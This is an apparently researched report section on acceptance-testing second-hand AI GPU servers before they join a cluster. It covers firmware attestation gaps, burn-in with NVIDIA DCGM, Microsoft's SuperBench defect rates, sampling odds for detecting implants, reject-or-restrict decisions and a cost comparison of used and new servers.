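Genuine firmware can still be dangerous. Mondoo's *CVE 2024 0141* describes a flaw in the start-up firmware of eight-GPU Hopper systems that could let someone with access to a GPU put it out of service. NVIDIA wrote the vulnerable firmware, so a match with the reference values does not show that it is safe. Similarly, a valid signature on one of Supermicro's older BMC images does not show that the image is safe.

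Manufacturers can revoke and replace bad firmware. NVIDIA's verifier gives a warning if a certificate is on hold, and its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists the status of each set of reference values. NVIDIA also does not support downgrading Hopper systems that use its confidential-computing features from release 1.8.0 or later to release 1.7.1 or earlier. These measures help only after the manufacturer has discovered the flaw, and only if the second owner can get the update. The buyer should therefore set a minimum version for each component and reject anything older, even if it passes attestation.

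An earlier owner who extracted a processor's attestation key could still forge its reports. Revoking the key would stop this, but the manufacturer first has to learn that somebody has it. A buyer with physical access has a better defense, because the forged report still has to reach the verifier, most likely through malicious software on the server. The buyer can rewrite the BMC and UEFI chips, install a new system drive and run the test on an isolated bench, which leaves the attacker far fewer places to hide that software. A customer who rents the server remotely can't take these precautions and has to trust the cloud company's account of where the processor came from.

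If a large cloud company wrote its own BMC firmware, the server maker may have no reference values for the buyer to check it against. The buyer could compare the servers in a batch with one another, but this would not reveal a change made to all of them. Installing the server maker's standard firmware is better, if it exists and the board accepts it. If the board accepts only firmware signed by the cloud company, the buyer needs that company to supply the correct digests, which is possible only if the buyer knows which company it was.

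## Operators' acceptance tests before a used server joins a cluster

Cryptographic checks leave gaps, so a buyer also needs to inspect the server physically, install fresh firmware and run long tests under load. No operator or refurbisher appears to have published a complete procedure for used AI servers, so the sequence below combines the tests that cloud companies run on new servers with the precautions needed for firmware left by a previous owner.

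### The order of the checks

| Step | What it catches or removes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree on terms before paying | Sellers who refuse testing or returns | Faults in the machines themselves |
| 2. Inspect the unplugged server | Interposers, missing parts, damaged connectors | Altered firmware, faults inside chips |
| 3. Connect it only to an isolated network | Attempts to contact outside machines | An implant that stays quiet |
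| 4. Record serial numbers and error counters | Swapped parts, known memory faults | Falsified serial numbers and logs |
| 5. Copy the existing firmware | Differences from the manufacturer's image | Chips that the technician cannot read or has no genuine copy for |
| 6. Replace passwords and keys | Access that former owners kept | Access through altered firmware |
| 7. Reinstall the firmware | Implants in the chips the technician rewrites | Implants in other chips |
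| 8. Run attestation where the hardware supports it | Unapproved firmware in the parts it covers | Wear, stolen keys, parts it does not cover |
| 9. Burn in the server | Weak, slow or badly connected parts | Implants, faults that develop later |
| 10. Admit it to the cluster gradually | Faults that appear only in large or long jobs | An implant that waits for valuable weights |

A buyer has the most leverage before it pays, so the test terms come first. RDP, a hardware vendor, recommends agreeing on a written test plan before the hardware ships. For every test, the plan gives the command, the pass mark and the evidence to keep. RDP suggests pass marks within 5–10% of the vendor's own figures. The plan should also fix the software settings, because a seller could otherwise blame the buyer's configuration for a slow server. NVIDIA routinely sees training speeds differ by 8–12% between its partners'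 clusters and its own reference designs, often because of settings.

The operator inspects the server and sets up the isolated network before connecting power, because a BMC starts as soon as it has electricity. While the server is open and unplugged, a technician can also use external equipment to copy the contents of its BMC and UEFI chips, completing the most important part of step 5 early. Imbue's *From bare metal to a 70B model* describes how the AI company set up a cluster of 511 new Dell servers with a separate network used only for BMCs and other management functions. A buyer of used servers can build a similar network, cut it off from everything else, and watch it for unexpected traffic.

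Steps 4 and 5 preserve evidence. Once a technician has rewritten a chip, nobody can find out what was on it or hold the seller responsible. Error counters can change too. Dell's *PowerEdge* support page explains that resetting a GPU applies pending memory repairs, so a buyer who resets it before reading the counters may not learn that a repair was pending.

Changing the passwords before reinstalling the firmware keeps former owners from logging in during the work. But an altered BMC could record the new passwords, so the technician should change them again once the firmware is reinstalled. The same step should cover login keys, the certificates that approve start-up software, and any ownership lock on the firmware.

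Attestation comes after the reinstallation because its result should describe the firmware the server will run. Burn-in follows because new firmware can fix faults or introduce them. Imbue fixed several faults with firmware updates, including drives that froze the whole machine. The cloud company Crusoe repeats some of its tests after every upgrade because a bad update can make a healthy server faulty (Akesson and Volta, 2026, *Healthy by design*).

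### GPU health tests

Many operators use the diagnostics in NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) for burn-in. NVIDIA's *DCGM Diagnostics* lists four levels, each including the tests in the levels below it. The times are upper limits for a server with eight H100-generation GPUs.

| Level | What it adds | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drivers, access to the GPUs, pending or failed memory repairs | 2.5 seconds |
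| 2 | GPU memory, and the connections between GPUs and the rest of the server | 10.5 minutes |
| 3 | Sustained computation, heavy power use, communication among GPUs | 35 minutes |
| 4 | Longer memory tests and sudden changes in power demand | 2.25 hours |

Acceptance tests put a load on the GPU, while ordinary monitoring only collects readings during normal work. NVIDIA's *Diagnostics* warns that a server with no recorded health problems can still fail an active test. A clean monitoring history from the seller therefore does not replace an acceptance test.

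Level 4 is worth the extra time on used servers because it includes a test for unstable power delivery. Crusoe runs a similar test that raises and lowers the load 20 times. According to Akesson and Volta, this test exposes weak power hardware that passes under a steady load.

Whether a server passes also depends on the test's thresholds. One DCGM test measures the speed of PCIe, the connection between a GPU and the rest of the server, but its default minimum bandwidth is zero. NVIDIA's example settings for one H100 model accept a third-generation PCIe link, although the card supports the fifth generation, which is four times as fast. A GPU with a worn connector may fall back to a slower link to stay stable, and it could pass with these settings. Crusoe marks any link below its rated speed as critical. A fifth-generation link with 16 lanes loses 87.5% of its bandwidth if it drops to the third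 generation with eight lanes, because it then has half as many lanes, each a quarter as fast. Akesson and Volta incorrectly give the loss as 75%.

The buyer should compare error counters before and after burn-in. ServerPartDeals does this with used drives, reading each drive's health log before and after its stress tests. For GPU clusters, RDP suggests a day or two of computing close to full power and another day of network traffic. A server passes only if it has no uncorrectable memory errors and makes no new row replacements in the final 48 hours. These limits come from a vendor's guide rather than an experiment, but they are easy to write into a contract.

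A flag for a failed row replacement or for errors in the GPU's on-chip memory justifies rejecting the GPU immediately. NVIDIA sets the on-chip memory flag when one section of that memory has more than two distinct uncorrectable errors, or more than four, depending on the type of error protection.

A GPU can fail a DCGM test because of software, cooling or the server around it, so a failure does not prove that the GPU is bad. NVIDIA does not accept DCGM results as grounds for a return and relies instead on a separate field diagnostic, which Dell recommends when a fault persists after a reset. A buyer of used servers should agree with the seller in advance on which test they will use to settle a dispute.

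### Tests across several servers

Servers that pass their tests individually can still fail when they run together. NVIDIA's *Multi-Node Diagnostics* describes a test that runs matrix arithmetic, data copying and communication at the same time on every GPU in a group of servers. The test is for rack-scale systems in which NVLink connects the servers. Most second-hand A100 and H100 servers communicate over a network such as InfiniBand instead, so their buyers need tests that use NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication among GPUs, over that network.

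A script that only checks for an error code isn't enough for either kind of test. NVIDIA's command can return the success code even when the servers have failed the test. Its two bandwidth tests don't apply a minimum speed, so the buyer has to compare their measurements with those from a system known to be good.

Network faults may appear only under heavy traffic. Imbue found that many InfiniBand ports had high error rates or kept dropping their connections, but only when in use. Its engineers therefore sent as much data as possible through every port at once and disabled the ports that failed. A separate communication test sometimes took 12 to 24 hours to reveal a stall, so they ran it only on new servers or when they suspected a fault.

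Testing every pair of network cards takes too long in a large cluster. In a cluster of 1,200 servers with eight cards each, the 9,600 cards form about 46 million pairs. Microsoft found a way to test all the pairs in 9,599 rounds without using any card twice in a round. Its quicker method needs only three rounds in a network with three layers of switches, because it tests each card once at each distance. It finds a generally bad card or link but can miss a fault that affects only one route.

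### Microsoft's SuperBench study

The best published figures on how many AI servers fail acceptance tests come from Microsoft. *SuperBench* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Microsoft had used for two years to test servers in its Azure cloud. The system tests single components, such as memory and network cards, and then does short training runs of common AI models. Running every test each time would waste computing time, so the system also predicts which servers are likely to fail and chooses the most useful tests for them.

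Deciding what counts as slow is the hard part, because a chip's specifications do not predict exactly how fast it will train a model. SuperBench compares each server's full range of measurements with a typical result from the others. It flags servers that differ too much, recalculates the typical result without them, and repeats this until the remaining servers' results are similar enough. In one evaluation, the required similarity was 95%.

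Over 90 days, Microsoft tested more than 3,000 servers with over 24,000 A100s while building new clusters. It flagged 10.36% of the servers as defective. The table shows the share of servers that failed each of the selected tests, and one server could fail several.

| Test | Servers flagged |
|---|---|
| A network card sending data to itself | 6.04% |
| Copying data between main memory and the GPUs | 2.03% |
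| Training BERT, a language model | 1.59% |
| CPU response time | 1.33% |
| Computing and communicating at the same time | 0.33% |
| Communication among GPUs over NVLink | 0.30% |
| Matrix multiplication on the GPUs alone | 0.23% |

The network-card test alone flagged more than half of the defective servers, while the test of plain GPU arithmetic flagged about one in 45. A buyer who runs only a GPU stress test would miss most defects of the kind Microsoft found. In a separate group of clusters, 21.5% of the servers that had slowed down did so on only one of six common workloads, so the buyer should also run its own training software as part of the tests.

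These were new servers, so the 10.36% is not a failure rate for used ones. Xiong and colleagues had no independent way to confirm which servers were defective, so strict limits may have flagged some healthy ones. The method can also miss a fault if every server in a batch has it, because the faulty result then looks typical. A buyer of used servers should therefore compare at least a few of them with published results or with machines from another source.

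Xiong and colleagues also report that, in one cluster, the average time to a server's next incident fell from 719 hours after its first incident to 152 hours after its twentieth. Part of the drop probably reflects a few bad servers, since only those reach 20 incidents. Buyers still have good reason to check repair histories closely and avoid servers with long ones.

Memory repairs were also a warning sign. Of the servers with more than ten corrected errors that had led to row replacements, 83.3% ran real workloads more slowly than they should, compared with 5.6% of those with one to ten. However, the group with more than ten made up only 0.18% of all servers, which is five or six machines if the sample was about 3,000.

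Microsoft's most striking result comes from a simulation in which testing raised the average time between incidents from 11.59 hours to 262.05 hours, a factor of 22.61. The simulation assumed that the full set of tests finds every problem, and that a faulty server takes 36 hours to repair without testing but only one hour to replace with testing, because healthy spares are ready. A buyer with few spares should expect a smaller benefit.

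### What operators and refurbishers say they reject

Public accounts describe the tests in more detail than the results. Crusoe runs up to 30 tests on each server before customers can use it. If a server fails any of them, technicians repair or replace it and test it again before it enters the fleet. Akesson and Volta list some of the faults Crusoe has caught, including growing memory errors, misconfigured network ports, drives with sudden delays and power problems caused by wrong settings. They do not say what share of servers fail.

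Imbue reports that about 10% of its 511 servers failed to start at first, mostly because of physical problems such as missing wires and broken power supplies. Technicians had to reseat internal PCIe cables in about a quarter of the servers, presumably because earlier maintenance had disturbed them. The cables run between the case and the GPUs, so anyone who works on the GPUs can knock them loose. This fault is especially likely in a refurbished server, because its GPUs may have been removed and replaced more than once.

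Together AI warns in *A practitioner's guide to testing and running large GPU clusters* that new clusters also often contain parts that were assembled or configured wrongly, or that never worked. In AMD's acceptance guide, operators test each server on its own before testing the cluster. *Closing the GPU Cluster Validation Gap* (Yeruva, 2026) describes AMD software that automates such checks.

Refurbishers publish less about their testing. Epoka, which resells used equipment, says its technicians replace, repair or reject broken parts and then retest the system, but it gives no rejection rate. HPE advertises its testing of recertified GPU systems, but its launch announcement doesn't describe the tests. HPE told Martins that 84% of the 4.3 million items it processed in 2025 went on to reuse or resale. That figure covers all kinds of equipment, including PCs, and an item can be recycled because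 nobody wants it, so it is not a pass rate. A buyer should ask a refurbisher how many GPU servers it tested last year, how many failed and which tests they failed.

### Testing 60 of 1,200 servers

Suppose a company wants to buy 1,200 used H100 servers with eight GPUs each. The eBay cluster that Tom's Hardware reported on had the same number of GPUs, though they were A100s. The buyer cannot test every server before paying, so it picks 60 at random to test.

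If 5% of a batch of 1,200 servers are faulty, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one faulty server (1 − 0.95^60). On average, the sample would include three and leave 57 faulty servers untested. If the operator found three, the true fault rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%, or about 12 to 170 servers.

Testing a sample of servers can reveal common defects, but it is unlikely to catch a rare implant. If somebody has altered one server out of 1,200, a sample of 60 has a 5% chance of including it, and the test still has to detect the implant. With five altered servers, the chance of including at least one is about 23%. To have a 95% chance of including a single altered server, the buyer would have to test 1,140.

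Testing a sample is most useful for deciding whether to accept the shipment. The buyer should choose the serial numbers itself, because a seller could offer its best machines. Every server still needs burn-in after delivery, since one bad machine can stop a large job.

Operators should also check the firmware on every server, and cost is a poor reason to skip this. If a technician needs an hour per server to read, compare and rewrite the BMC and UEFI chips, checking all 1,200 servers costs $120,000 at $100 an hour. Finding genuine firmware images for the comparison may be harder than paying for the work.

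### When to reject, repair or restrict a server

No published standard defines when a buyer should reject a used server. Wear is relatively easy to diagnose, because a faulty part usually fails again when the technician repeats the test. A GPU that fails in two different servers is almost certainly faulty, but if two good GPUs fail in the same slot, the technician should suspect the board or its cables.

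Unexplained firmware is more serious because whoever altered one chip may have altered others, so erasing it may not be enough. The buyer should keep the copy of the firmware, set aside the server and everything else from the same source, and ask the seller and the manufacturer for an explanation. There may be an innocent one, such as an old release or an operator's custom firmware. If nobody can explain the difference, returning the server is safer than cleaning it.

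Replacing the main board makes sense when the board is the only part in doubt, for example because its BMC accepts only firmware signed by a former owner. A new board usually brings new BMC and UEFI chips, but the GPUs, network cards and drives keep their old firmware. The existing processors may also fail to start in the new board if fuses tie them to another manufacturer. If the replacement board is also used, the buyer has to check it from the beginning.

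Many servers will neither clearly pass nor clearly fail. An A100 server might have clean BMC firmware and survive burn-in, yet contain GPUs that cannot produce a signed report. Such a server can still run openly released models, process public data or test software. It should have its own network and storage and hold no passwords that work elsewhere. A label in the job scheduler is not enough, because an administrator under pressure could remove it and send a valuable model to the server.

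Restricting a server protects secrets but does not make its results correct. A server with silent data corruption could still spoil a public dataset that the laboratory later uses to train its main model. Important results from restricted servers therefore need checking, for example by repeating a random part of the work on a trusted machine.

Servers without restrictions should also join the main cluster gradually. As a rule of thumb, Imbue expects about 3% of the machines in a cluster with the newest hardware to break each week, but a few bad servers account for repeated failures. Its engineers built up a "golden" group of servers that had proved reliable. A buyer could do the same, starting with short jobs that are easy to rerun and adding more servers as each group passes. This finds unreliable hardware, but not an implant that causes no failures.

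### What validation costs

Introl's *Secondary GPU Markets*, a blog post by an infrastructure company, puts certified refurbished GPU servers at 30–40% below the price of new ones. The figures are rough, and they leave out the cost of checking the machines. The example below uses a smaller discount of 25% and compares a purchase that includes return rights with one that is "as is" at the same price. It assumes that:

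- A new server costs $240,000, close to Stoa's illustrative price, and a used one costs $180,000.
- Each used server needs 12 more hours of staff time than a new one, at $100 an hour.
- The extra checks delay the cluster by two weeks, during which each GPU could have earned $2.35 an hour.
- 10% of the used servers arrive faulty. Returning one for a full refund costs $2,000, while keeping one costs $100,000 in repairs and lost value.
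- 1% of the GPUs fail each year for three years. The buyer has no warranty for these failures, so it buys 36 extra servers to supply 288 spare GPUs.

| Millions of dollars, for 1,200 servers | With return rights | "As is" |
|---|---|---|
| Saving on the purchase price | 72.0 | 72.0 |
| Extra staff time | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| Two weeks' delay | −7.6 | −7.6 |
| Servers that arrive faulty | −0.2 | −12.0 |
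| Spare servers | −6.5 | −6.5 |
| **Remaining saving** | **56.3** | **44.5** |

Return rights are worth about $11.8 million here, or $9,800 per server, so an "as is" seller would have to cut its price by at least that much to match an offer that includes them. Staff time costs much less than delay. Doubling the hours spent on each server would cost less than waiting three more days, so a buyer in a hurry would do better to hire more technicians than to skip tests. With these assumptions, buying used stops saving money when the discount falls below about 6% with return rights, or about 10% without them.

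The example also assumes that new and used servers will be useful for the same number of years. If a new server lasts five years and a used one three, the new one costs $48,000 a year and the used one $60,000, before validation costs. A used server would then have to cost less than $144,000 to be cheaper per year.

The table also leaves out the cost of stolen weights. If a theft would cost a laboratory $5 billion, raising the probability of theft by just over 1 percentage point would cancel the $56.3 million saving.
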